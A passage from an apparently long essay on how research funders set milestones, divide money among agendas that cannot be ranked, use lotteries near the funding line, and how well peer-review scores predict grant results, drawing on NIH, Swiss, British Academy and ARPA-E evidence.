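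The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. This is a good example of replacing an internal measure with an external one. Comparing the autoencoders with a probe, a rival method that needs little compute, was essential. Detectors built from their features did respectably on familiar requests, and without the probe the team could easily have counted them as a success.

The bad result came from only a small set of tasks. Researchers trying to detect harmful requests know what they are looking for, whereas the best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. In the same month, researchers at Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders had helped people find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. Google DeepMind's team had said it might return to sparse autoencoders, and it never stopped working on them completely. In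 December 2025 the team argued that interpretability research in general should be chosen by its results on measurable tasks, and the laboratory also released a large new set of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use. Cutting the agenda back, as ARPA-E's directors can do with theirs, allowed the team to act on the bad result without relying on it completely.

### How milestones go wrong

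Nearly everyone involved in a milestone wants the team to pass it. The researchers want the money, and the manager who chose the project doesn't want to have chosen a failure. Loose wording or a generous judge can make passing easier. In the worked case, the gain disappears once 62% of doomed agendas pass instead of 20%, even if 90% of sound ones still do. The Department of Energy guards against this by giving outside experts' judgment more weight than the company's, but most of its numerical targets are confidential because they would reveal the companies' designs. The public can therefore see that a company passed, but not how hard that was.

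Hard milestones also take time to write. According to Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025), the Department of Energy chose its eight fusion companies in spring 2023 and didn't finish negotiating with them until June 2024. A year of negotiation is tolerable for a programme meant to last a decade but far too long for a two-year grant.

Goals can also change after work has begun. ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in France, was meant to start its first experiments in 2020 at a total cost of $10 billion. Its managers moved full operation to 2035 in 2016 and to 2039 in 2024, adding $5.2 billion each time, according to the Congressional Research Service. At each of these points, the partners should have ignored the money already spent and asked whether the finished machine would be worth the remaining cost. The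 answer can be yes even after a disastrous overrun. But when a project has one huge machine and no cheap early test, the question comes up only when few options remain.

Changing a milestone is often right, because the researchers have learned that the old one measured something unimportant. But a team that has learned this and a team that is hiding a failure will both ask for a new target. A funder can make them easier to tell apart by keeping the original wording and date on file, recording the reason for each change, and having someone other than the project's manager approve it. The funder can then report how many projects met their original milestones and how many met their latest ones.

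Dropping the slow starters may be the most expensive mistake. Each sound agenda in the worked case is worth $80 million, and a funder who uses a test suited to fast-moving work will drop many of the slower ones. Many researchers had given up on neural networks by the 1970s, and most of the field wasn't convinced until a network won an image-recognition contest in 2012. A funder with annual milestones would have stopped long before then. But like the other famous programmes, neural networks are no guide to how many slow starters ever succeed.

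The economist Gustavo Manso argues that how patient a funder should be depends on the kind of work it funds. As the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) summarises his argument, a funder that wants steady improvements to a known technology can pay for short-term performance and end projects that fail. A funder that wants people to explore has to tolerate early failure and give them a long time, since exploring involves trying many things that don't work. Researchers who know they will lose their grant after one bad year will stick to what they are sure they can do. A strict milestone can therefore change which projects people propose, an effect the worked case leaves out.

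The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects. It appoints them for five years, is fairly forgiving at the first review, and gives those it drops time to find other money. The NIH, through its standard R01 grant, funds a specified project, sometimes for a shorter period, and is much less forgiving at renewal. The study followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators and 393 similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mostly on ordinary grants.

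After statistical adjustment, a Howard Hughes appointment was associated with 39% more papers, and with 96% more papers in the most-cited 1% of the literature. The investigators moved into new subjects more often. They also published more papers that drew fewer citations than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

However, the institute looks for people who are about to do something remarkable, and the adjustment can correct for their past publications but not for everything else the selectors saw in them. The appointment also brought more money and prestige than an ordinary grant, so patience may explain only part of the difference. Citations are a narrow measure of success, and the study covers only one field of science and people who were already very successful. Still, talent alone doesn't easily explain why the investigators had both more hits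 and more flops, since better scientists with the same habits should have had fewer flops.

The Howard Hughes investigators were reviewed after five years, and some lost their funding. The study is therefore evidence about how long a stage should last and how harshly to judge it, and doesn't support funding people forever. A few months' work on the worm instrument can show whether the dye kills the neurons, so a short first stage costs little and could save millions. Work on the theorem would need something closer to the Howard Hughes arrangement, with five years of support followed by a review of whether the mathematicians had predicted anything new.

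## Dividing money among agendas that cannot be ranked

Even with good forecasts and well-written milestones, the funder must still choose among three groups that want its $10 million. Suppose the worm instrument, the theorem and the AI tests would each cost the full amount. A panel has scored the value of each project's success on two scales, one for science and one for safety. Within each scale, value is proportional to points, so 40 scientific points are worth twice as much as 20. But the groups' supporters can't agree on how many scientific points a safety point is worth. The estimates below use invented numbers.

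| Agenda | Chance of success | Value of success: science | Value of success: safety | Expected science | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 50% | 40 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Theorem | 4% | 100 | 500 | 4 | 20 |
| Tests | 90% | 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 18 |

### Two checks before weighing anything

The funder should first look for an agenda that loses to another on every count. The theorem beats the tests by 4 to 1.8 on science and by 20 to 18 on safety. It is therefore the better buy at any exchange rate, and the funder can drop the tests without deciding how much safety is worth. (This holds only if there is money for just one agenda. With $20 million, someone who cared mainly about safety would pay for both the theorem and the tests.)

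However, the theorem's 4% chance of success came from one choice of reference class, and another choice gave 0.5%. At 0.5%, the theorem's expected value is 0.5 scientific points and 2.5 safety points, both lower than the tests' values.

The other check is to find the exchange rate at which the ranking flips, as in the first sift. If a safety point is worth w scientific points, the instrument is worth 20 + 0.5w scientific points and the theorem 4 + 20w. The instrument therefore ranks higher only if w is less than 16/19.5, or about 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the theorem's chance of success.

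| Theorem's chance | Instrument is best if w is | Theorem is best if w is | Tests are best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | below 0.82 | above 0.82 | never |
| 3.5% | below 0.97 | 0.97 to 3.4 | above 3.4 |
| 2.5% | below 1.04 | never | above 1.04 |
| 0.5% | below 1.04 | never | above 1.04 |

With a 2.5% chance of success, the theorem still beats the tests on science and the instrument on safety, so neither rival beats it on both. But no exchange rate between science and safety makes it the best choice when its chance is below about 3.3%.

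A funder who thinks a safety point is worth half a scientific point can choose the instrument, which is the best choice in every row. For a funder who thinks it is worth two, the theorem is the best choice if its chance of being proved is above 3.4%, and the tests are if it is below. Nobody can tell a 3% chance from a 4% chance for a theorem that people have failed to prove for 20 years, but the funder can still decide by averaging the plausible figures. If 4% and 0.5% seem equally likely to be right, the average is 2.25%, and the tests are the better choice. The funder would have to be at least 84% sure of the higher figure to prefer the theorem.

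These checks may leave only one agenda standing. When they don't, funders have four main ways to divide the money.

### Explicit weights

The most direct method is to agree in advance how much weight each criterion gets. Bromley's sum of grades, which used such weights, was a simple version of what analysts call multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that the method brings structure to comparisons that people would otherwise make only by politics or intuition. It also leaves a record, so a critic can change a weight they dispute and recalculate the result.

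People often choose weights badly because they consider only how important each criterion is in general. The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends "swing weighting", which also considers how much the best and worst options differ on each criterion. If all three agendas were equally good for safety, safety should not affect the choice, even for someone who thinks it far more important than science.

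In the running example, the scientific scores range from 1.8 to 20 and the safety scores from 0.5 to 20. The panel would therefore ask whether a gain of 18.2 scientific points is worth more or less than a gain of 19.5 safety points. If it decides they are worth the same, the analyst rescales each criterion so that the worst agenda gets 0 and the best gets 100, then averages each agenda's two scores. The theorem scores 56, the instrument 50 and the tests 45.

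Suppose a reviewer persuades everyone that the theorem's chance is only 0.5%. If the analyst rescales the scores and keeps the equal weights, the tests get 53, the instrument 50 and the theorem 6. The tests have overtaken the instrument, although nobody has learned anything about either. This happens because the theorem no longer sets the top of the safety scale, so the scale is shorter and each safety point counts for more. The panel has to answer the swing question again whenever the range changes, or state its weights as an exchange rate from the start.

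Reviewers also need to know what the weights are. The Swiss National Science Foundation asks its panels to judge each proposal on several criteria and give it one score from 1 to 9. An outside review, CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), found widespread confusion about how to combine the criteria. If each panel member uses their own weights, the average score reflects an overall weighting that nobody chose.

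The strongest objection is that supporters of the instrument and supporters of the theorem may never agree on the weight w, and neither side would have a reason to accept an average of their weights. I think explicit weights are still worth calculating, because both sides' weights may lead the funder to the same choice.

### Separate budgets for different worldviews

Coefficient Giving deals with the exchange rate by dividing much of its money before it compares projects. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky notes, for example, that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1–10% as much. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, decided on "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". It used "worldview" to mean a highly debatable set of beliefs that favours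 a certain kind of giving.

In its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, the funder Coefficient Giving lists four worldviews. One favours measurable gains in human wellbeing, especially among the world's poorest people. The others favour preventing global catastrophes, advancing science and technology, and extending moral concern to animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among the four by how credible it finds each one, because it doubts that they share a common scale. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

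The case against dividing the money is that if one worldview offers far better opportunities than the rest, every dollar spent elsewhere is largely wasted. Coefficient Giving agrees that this would follow if anyone knew which worldview was right, but replies that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about values, so there may be no neutral way to choose. That is a good reason to distrust a single exchange rate, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money, since "credibility" has no unit either. Two people could accept the argument and still disagree about whether animals should get 5% of the budget or 40%.

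Fixed budgets can also waste money by the funder's own standards. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere (2023) points out that these budgets imply different relative values from year to year. Suppose a funder has one budget for science and another for safety. This year, the last $1 million for science buys 2 scientific points and the last $1 million for safety buys 1 safety point. Next year, the figures will be 1 scientific point and 2 safety points. If the funder moves $1 million from safety to science this year and back again next year, it gains one point of each kind without spending more. Sempere admits that such improvements would be hard to find in practice, because the funder would have to predict next year's opportunities and each budget's managers would have to trust the others to repay the loan.

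With $20 million split equally between science and safety, the science budget would pay for the instrument. The safety budget would pay for the theorem if its chance were above 3.6%, and otherwise for the tests. Nobody has to say what a safety point is worth. However, the people in charge of the safety budget have no reason to count the theorem's scientific value. If its chance is 3.5%, they will choose the tests, which gains half a safety point but loses 1.7 scientific points. The science budget could help fund the theorem, but only if the two sides talk to each other.

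### Spreading the money to get more from it

A funder who has settled on an exchange rate may still do better by funding several agendas. Suppose a safety point is worth one scientific point, so the theorem is worth 24 points and the instrument 20.5. If half the money gave each half its chance of success, splitting $10 million between them would produce about 22 points, which is worse than funding the theorem alone. But if returns diminish, so that half the money gives each 70% of its full chance, the split produces about 31. Splitting is better here if half the money gives each at least 54% of its full chance.

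Coefficient Giving makes the same argument for dividing its money among worldviews. Each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a very large funder that backed only one would fund mediocre projects there while good ones elsewhere went unfunded. The argument is much weaker for a small donor. Under the logarithmic returns of the first sift, adding $100,000 to a field that has already spent $10 million lowers the value of the next dollar by only 1%, so the donor's favourite agenda is still the best place for the last dollar of the gift.

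Many people would spread the money for a different reason, to make sure that something works. With $30 million, the funder could pay for all three agendas and have about a 95% chance of at least one success, if their outcomes were independent. Most of that chance comes from the tests, though, and a success there is worth far less than a proof of the theorem. Investors spread their money partly because they can be ruined, but Coefficient Giving notes that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy and can therefore take bigger risks.

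Trying an agenda can also teach the funder something. Staged funding uses this within one agenda, and the same reasoning applies to a choice between several. Suppose a funder values one safety point as much as two scientific points and thinks the theorem's chance is equally likely to be 4% or 0.5%. Without more information, the tests are the better choice, at 37.8 points. If a small pilot project could reveal the true chance, the funder would switch to the theorem half the time and get 44 points instead, for an average gain of 3.1 points. At the tests' rate of 37.8 points for $10 million, that gain makes the pilot worth up to about $800,000. A real pilot would give a less certain answer and be worth less.

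The same pilot is worth nothing to someone who thinks a safety point is worth half a scientific point, because they would choose the instrument whatever the result. "We will learn from it" can justify almost any grant, so a funder should ask which later decision the lesson might change. Coefficient Giving also sees benefits that are harder to measure, such as lessons from one field that help in another and being ready to expand whichever area turns out best. Those benefits seem real for a permanent institution with many staff, but they are hard to compare with the value of a specific project that goes unfunded.

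### Drawing lots near the funding line

Some funders use a lottery to decide between proposals that are too close to rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing so in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots when it has only enough money for some of a group of proposals of the same quality. It has had this option since 2021, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*.

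The Swiss procedure starts with panel members' scores. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model that corrects for strict and generous members and estimates the chance that each proposal is better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of its rivals' chances of being better. With two rivals whose chances are 30% and 60%, the expected rank is 1.9. The model also gives a range that has a 50% chance of containing the proposal's true rank. If that range overlaps the funding line, the proposal may go into the draw.

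Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from a February 2020 competition for junior fellowships. The medical panel could fund seven of the 14 proposals it had discussed. The method would have funded five outright, rejected five and drawn lots for two places among the other four. Three of the five panels would have needed no draw. A wider range would put more proposals into the draw. Heyard and colleagues say the choice of a 50% range was political, to keep the groups small.

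CultureBase found that on average 6% of submitted proposals went into a draw, ranging from 0 to 12% across funding schemes. Some panel members believed the figure was between a quarter and a third, and thought 5–10% would be reasonable, which is close to the actual average. Most applicants, reviewers and panel members supported the idea of a draw at the funding line, but a minority of panel members felt that using one meant abdicating their responsibility.

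The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, relies on chance much more. Since 2022 it has awarded research grants of up to £10,000 by lottery. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60% that pass all have the same chance of a grant. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

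Most of the effect seems to come from who applied, rather than from chance removing a bias in the old selection. These researchers' share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so their success relative to other applicants barely changed. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) support this reading in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*. Using the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison, they found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

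The extra applications give assessors more to check, although one aim of the trial was to reduce their work. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to judge the research itself. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* describes simulations and trials of such lotteries and concludes that the evidence so far is insufficient to call them a highly effective tool.

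There is also a theoretical objection to lotteries. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder can put probabilities on everything it is unsure about, some choice made without a lottery does at least as well on average as any lottery. This is because a lottery's expected value is an average of the values of its possible results, and an average can't exceed the best of them. If a safety point is worth two scientific points, the theorem at 4% is worth 44, the tests 37.8 and the instrument 21. A lottery that gives each an equal chance is worth about 34.

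Goldberg and colleagues nonetheless defend lotteries for a funder who can't assign such probabilities. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and nobody knows which is better. A funder who simply picks one may pick the worse, but tossing a coin gives a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever it is, and no other method guarantees a higher chance. Lotteries also save panels from inventing reasons to prefer one of two equal proposals, and they allow comparisons between winners and losers who differ only by luck.

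Under the British Academy's lottery rule, an excellent application can lose to one that barely passed. Goldberg and colleagues would forbid this when one proposal is clearly better. They also suggest representing disagreement about weights by giving each proposal the range of scores it gets under all reasonable weightings. Proposals whose ranges overlap would count as impossible to tell apart.

For the three agendas, a draw between those with overlapping score ranges would throw away useful information. If people agree only that a safety point is worth between 0.5 and 2 scientific points, the theorem at 4% scores between 14 and 44 and the tests between 11 and 38. The two scores rise and fall together as the exchange rate changes, and the theorem scores higher at every rate. But because the ranges overlap, the tests could still win a draw. The check for agendas that lose on every count therefore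 has to come before any draw.

Lotteries with sharp boundaries can also be too sensitive to a single review. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that a one-point change in one review could change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points in data from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation. That brings back the arbitrariness that lotteries should remove. They propose that the chance should rise steadily with the score. In one of their examples, four proposals with scores between 0 and 1 compete for two grants. The funder doubles each score and subtracts 0.6, a number chosen so that the chances add up to two. A result below zero counts as no chance, and a result above one counts as a certainty. A score of 0.4 therefore gives a 20% chance, and a score of 0.7 gives 80%.

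A funder with a few extra grants to give could instead let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel, which is known as a golden ticket. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that an AI conference had rejected. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer led to about as many later citations as choosing at random, and choosing those with the next-highest average scores led to more than either. Wang's random choice covered all the rejected papers, not only the close calls, so the result doesn't count against the Swiss lottery, but it does suggest that a lottery should be limited to proposals near the funding line.

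All these lotteries choose among proposals that one panel has judged on one scale. A draw between the instrument and the theorem would be different, because their scores are far apart on both counts and the difficulty is how to weigh one count against the other. Someone who agrees with Raz that reason can't guide such a choice may think a draw is the honest way to make it. Even so, it would be strange to spend $10 million on the result of a draw before asking whether the funder's own values favour one of them.

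### When to concentrate

Spreading the money is a mistake when an agenda is useless below a minimum size. Suppose the neuroscientists need the whole $10 million because a partly built instrument records nothing, while the theorem and the tests lose value in proportion to any cut. If the funder gives each group a third of the money, the expected result is about 1.9 scientific points and 12.7 safety points. Giving everything to the theorem raises the expected result to 4 and 20, which is better on both counts and therefore at any exchange rate between them. If the theorem's chance of success is only 0.5%, giving everything to the tests is better than the even split on both counts.

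Concentration also makes sense for a donor who is firmly convinced of one worldview, or whose gift is small compared with what others spend. Coefficient Giving divides its own money but accepts that such donors may reasonably focus on a single area. The research as a whole can still be diverse if donors choose different agendas. A small donor should therefore look at what others already fund before trying to build a balanced portfolio alone.

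When projects need a minimum amount of money, a lottery can be better than splitting the budget. If the instrument and the theorem each need the full $10 million, and the funder has tried and failed to rank them, giving each $5 million would achieve nothing. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance of full funding.

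## How well review scores have predicted results

Drawing lots near the funding line makes most sense if review scores can't distinguish between good proposals. The largest test of this uses NIH records of each grant's review score and what the grant went on to produce. Two teams analysed these records and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### One set of grants, two verdicts

A 2015 paper by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, covers 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. A panel of specialists had ranked each proposal against the others it saw that year and given it a percentile, with 0 as the best. The average grant was at about the 14th percentile. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations of those papers up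 to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work.

Reviewers might simply favor famous applicants, who tend to get cited anyway. To account for this, Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. Before the adjustment for track record, the citation gap was about 20%. Most of the scores' predictive power therefore didn't come from the applicants' track records, at least as far as Li and Agha could measure them.

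Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to be funded today. The NIH now rarely funds grants beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stop at around the 10th. Fang and colleagues therefore kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

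The best-known figure from Fang and colleagues is an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.54. They split the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half, with the line at 128 citations. Suppose someone draws one grant at random from each half and bets that the one with the better review score is the more-cited one. The AUC is the share of such bets they would win, counting a tie as half a win. Using the NIH's scores, they would win 54 bets in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss and 100 for perfect scores. The average percentile, where lower is better, was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the other.

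### A real trend in a lot of noise

Both results can be true, and the published figures are enough to show how. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. Two grants ten points apart therefore differed by 96 citations on average, which is a lot when the median R01 grant gets 116. But grants with the same score differed from one another far more, with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. The scores in this group had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, equivalent to 54 citations, so the share of the variation they explain is

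(54 ÷ 600)² ≈ 0.8%.

A trend can be steep and still be almost useless for predicting a single case.

The narrow range of scores makes the result look only slightly worse. Li and Agha's full set had a standard deviation of 10.2 points, and if the same trend had held across all of it, the scores would still have explained less than 3% of the variation. A review of the evidence on both sides on the blog Nintil also expresses doubt that the badly scored grants explain the disagreement, because Li and Agha's charts show the relationship at its steepest among the best scores. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy suspects that the statistical methods explain it instead. Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few grants with thousands of citations can dominate, while Li and Agha's model uses percentages. Clancy thinks percentages suit such skewed data better, but that the scores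 don't look very informative in either analysis.

How much this matters depends on how many decisions a funder makes. Someone choosing between two good proposals gets almost no help from a five-point difference. But suppose an agency can fund half of the proposals in the top 20 percentiles, and the proposals are spread evenly over that range. Funding the better-scored half instead of choosing at random would yield about 48 more citations per grant. Over thousands of grants, that could well be worth the reviewers' time, though neither study measured how much time they spent. The figure may be too high, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so later grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

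The two teams agree more than their titles suggest about where scores work best. Li and Agha found that grants scored near zero, the best end of the scale, produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that this difference is as large as the average grant's total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles the difference was 0.0004. Fang and colleagues also found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better got significantly more citations, and that differences among grants with worse scores were hard to see. They suggested that reviewers pick out the top 20% and leave the choice among those to chance or to the agency's priorities. Their data seem to fit better with funding the applications with the very best scores outright and drawing lots only among those below them.

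### What happened to the rejected proposals

Neither team had results for the proposals the NIH turned down, which are most of them. A panel might be excellent at rejecting hopeless ideas, but a study of funded grants would not show it.

In 2009 the NIH received extra money under a stimulus law and spent $1.7 billion of it on projects it would normally have rejected. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim found that normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than these extra ones. The normally funded projects also had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5%, against 4% for the extra projects. So the NIH's usual choices were better on average, as Li and Agha would predict. But the study compared all the projects above the usual funding line, including the outstanding ones, with a batch below it. Nintil guesses that the extra projects had scored in the 20s rather than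 the 60s, in which case the study provides little evidence about truly bad proposals.

Journals are easier to study because authors usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Clancy describes a study of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better reviews later got more citations, even if the journal had rejected them. In another study, three medical journals rejected the 14 submissions that were later cited most. Journal reviewers also have an easier job than grant reviewers, since they can read the results.

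### How far reviewers agree

A score can't predict much if it depends on who reads the proposal. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications in a process closely modeled on the NIH's. They found no agreement among the reviewers and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research.

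Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that people have read too much into that estimate of zero reliability. Reliability, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they were probably all good, and reviewers had few real differences to agree about. With so few reviews, the estimate was also uncertain, and the true figure could have been as high as 0.14. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, the same three researchers analyzed 72 biomedical proposals of every quality, each with three reviews. A single review had a reliability of about 0.4 over the whole set, but the estimate dropped towards zero, and sometimes to exactly zero, when they kept only the best-scored proposals.

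That shows peer review isn't arbitrary, but it won't reassure a funder who can afford only one proposal in ten and has to choose among the good ones. Erosheva and colleagues reply that reviewers haven't been asked to make that choice. NIH reviewers score each proposal against everything that might be submitted, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could rank the best ones if asked. A second round that rates only the strongest proposals would be a fairer test, and a funder could run one cheaply.

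The newest and largest study gives low figures even without such a narrow selection. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging helps, and if one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

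If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the average of 3 reviews has a reliability of 0.43. Averaging 12 reviews raises it to 0.75, the usual threshold for "good" reliability. The four funders typically used 3 to 5 reviewers per proposal, but would have needed 8 to 14 to reach that threshold.

Most of Hesselberg and colleagues' guesses about the causes of disagreement were wrong. They expected specialists to agree more, but specialists disagreed about 15% more. Giving reviewers responsibility for assessing a proposal in depth reduced disagreement by about 6%. Reviewers' lasting habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that training or recalibrating reviewers would not help much. That conclusion may go too far, because they measured how far each score was from the average but not whether it was above or below. A reviewer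 who is always a point too harsh therefore looks the same as one who is always a point too generous. Correcting for strictness, as the Swiss funder's model does, could still be worthwhile.

Discussion increases agreement within a panel, but not necessarily between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement within mock panels rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between different panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, no better than chance. Even when a panel is unanimous, another panel might have agreed on a different judgment.

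Reviewers seem to agree more readily on which proposals are weak than on which are strong. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for about 81% of the weaker proposals but only about a third of the top ones. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which had far more room below the funding threshold than above it, so two reviewers could give very different scores and still both reject a proposal.

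AI models can also score proposals, and using one model for all of them would remove the luck of which reviewer gets which proposal. But showing that a model matches human scores wouldn't show that it predicts results. If one human review has a reliability of 0.2, even a model that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large panel would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with a single reviewer's scores. A better test would be to have the model score old proposals and compare its scores with the projects' results. Later papers in the training data may reveal which projects worked, so a fair test needs either a model whose training data end before the results came in or new proposals and several years to wait for their results.

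### Novel and risky proposals

Reviewers who agree with one another could still all misjudge unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using the same medical-school competition that showed how harshly reviewers score proposals close to their own specialty. Each of 142 researchers assessed about 15 of 150 short proposals. The team measured a proposal's novelty by taking the standard keywords for its subject and methods and calculating the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

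Reviewers' scores rose a little as proposals became more novel, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower out of 10 than the least novel, after adjusting for the author's record and for features such as length and number of references.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, so the most unusual proposals may really have been worse, which they say they can't rule out. Many keyword pairs have never appeared together because nobody had a reason to combine them. There are no later results to check, so the experiment shows that reviewers marked down very novel ideas but not whether those ideas deserved lower scores.

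Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) separate novelty from risk in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* They examined whether the NIH renewed each of 103,164 grants when its first or latest term ended. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's papers had extreme results (hits or flops), whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved into a new area, and whether the topic stood out from others' work in the field. On each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth. The gap was larger for new investigators. Novel grants, however, were more likely to be renewed, contrary to what Boudreau's experiment would suggest. Reviewers in that experiment judged only an idea, while a renewal panel can also see what the idea has produced.

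Renewing risky work less often isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of it fails and a panel should notice. The first version of the paper had a better test of whether panels are too strict. If they hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should do better than the safe ones they renew. Patents did cite later papers from the renewed risky grants more often. This suggests that the panels were too hard on risk, though patents are only one kind of benefit.

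### Judging before and after the work

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that this sort of caution doesn't require bias. In their model, research is valuable to the extent that it changes what people believe, so before the work is done, its value depends on how probable each result is. A scientist planning a paper uses their own probabilities, because the result will be known by the time a journal sees the work. A grant reviewer has to judge the work before there is a result, so the reviewer's probabilities matter instead.

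Their example is a mission that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70% of scientists are convinced there is none, 30% are equally convinced there is, and changing one person's mind is worth 1. A scientist who is sure there is life expects the result to convert the 70%, so the mission is worth 0.7 to them as a future publication. Grant reviewers on either side who consider only what they themselves would learn value it at zero, because they are already sure of the answer. If they instead consider how it would change other people's minds, their average valuation is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42.

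The same thing happens when people are less certain. Gross and Bergstrom measure surprise with a standard score. If someone gave a claim probability r, learning for certain that it's true is worth (1 − r)² and learning that it's false is worth r². Suppose a mathematician is 90% sure that a new method will work for the invented theorem, reviewers give it 10%, and a study would settle the question. The mathematician expects the study to be worth 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.73, to the reviewers. The reviewers expect it to be worth 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If everyone instead gave a claim a 50% chance, both would expect a study of it to be worth 0.25. So the mathematician would rather test the new method and the reviewers would rather fund the study of the 50% claim, even though they all want to learn as much as possible.

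The model can't show whose estimate is right. If the reviewers' 10% is a better estimate than the mathematician's 90%, they are right to refuse, and most people with a bold method probably overrate it. Gross and Bergstrom also assume that the questions are equally important, which rarely holds for agendas with different goals. Their most practical advice is to tell reviewers whose beliefs to think about. Reviewers who consider what they themselves would learn will avoid research that could settle a controversy, while those who consider what the field would learn will seek it out. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that funders seldom specify which to consider. Scoring probability and value separately would also help.

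### When one person can overrule the scores

Some agencies let one person choose which proposals to fund. ARPA-E, the energy agency known for ending and reshaping projects, collects outside reviews, but a programme director decides which proposals to recommend and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to study how directors chose. Their data covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%, and results from 165 finished projects.

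To find out which projects owed their funding to a director, the study compared each programme's choices with those it would have made on review scores alone. A battery programme that chose nine of 74 proposals, for example, would have taken the nine with the highest average scores. Under this rule, 55% of the finished projects would not have been funded. If directors had picked at random, the figure would have been about 69%, so scores had some influence on their choices, but not much.

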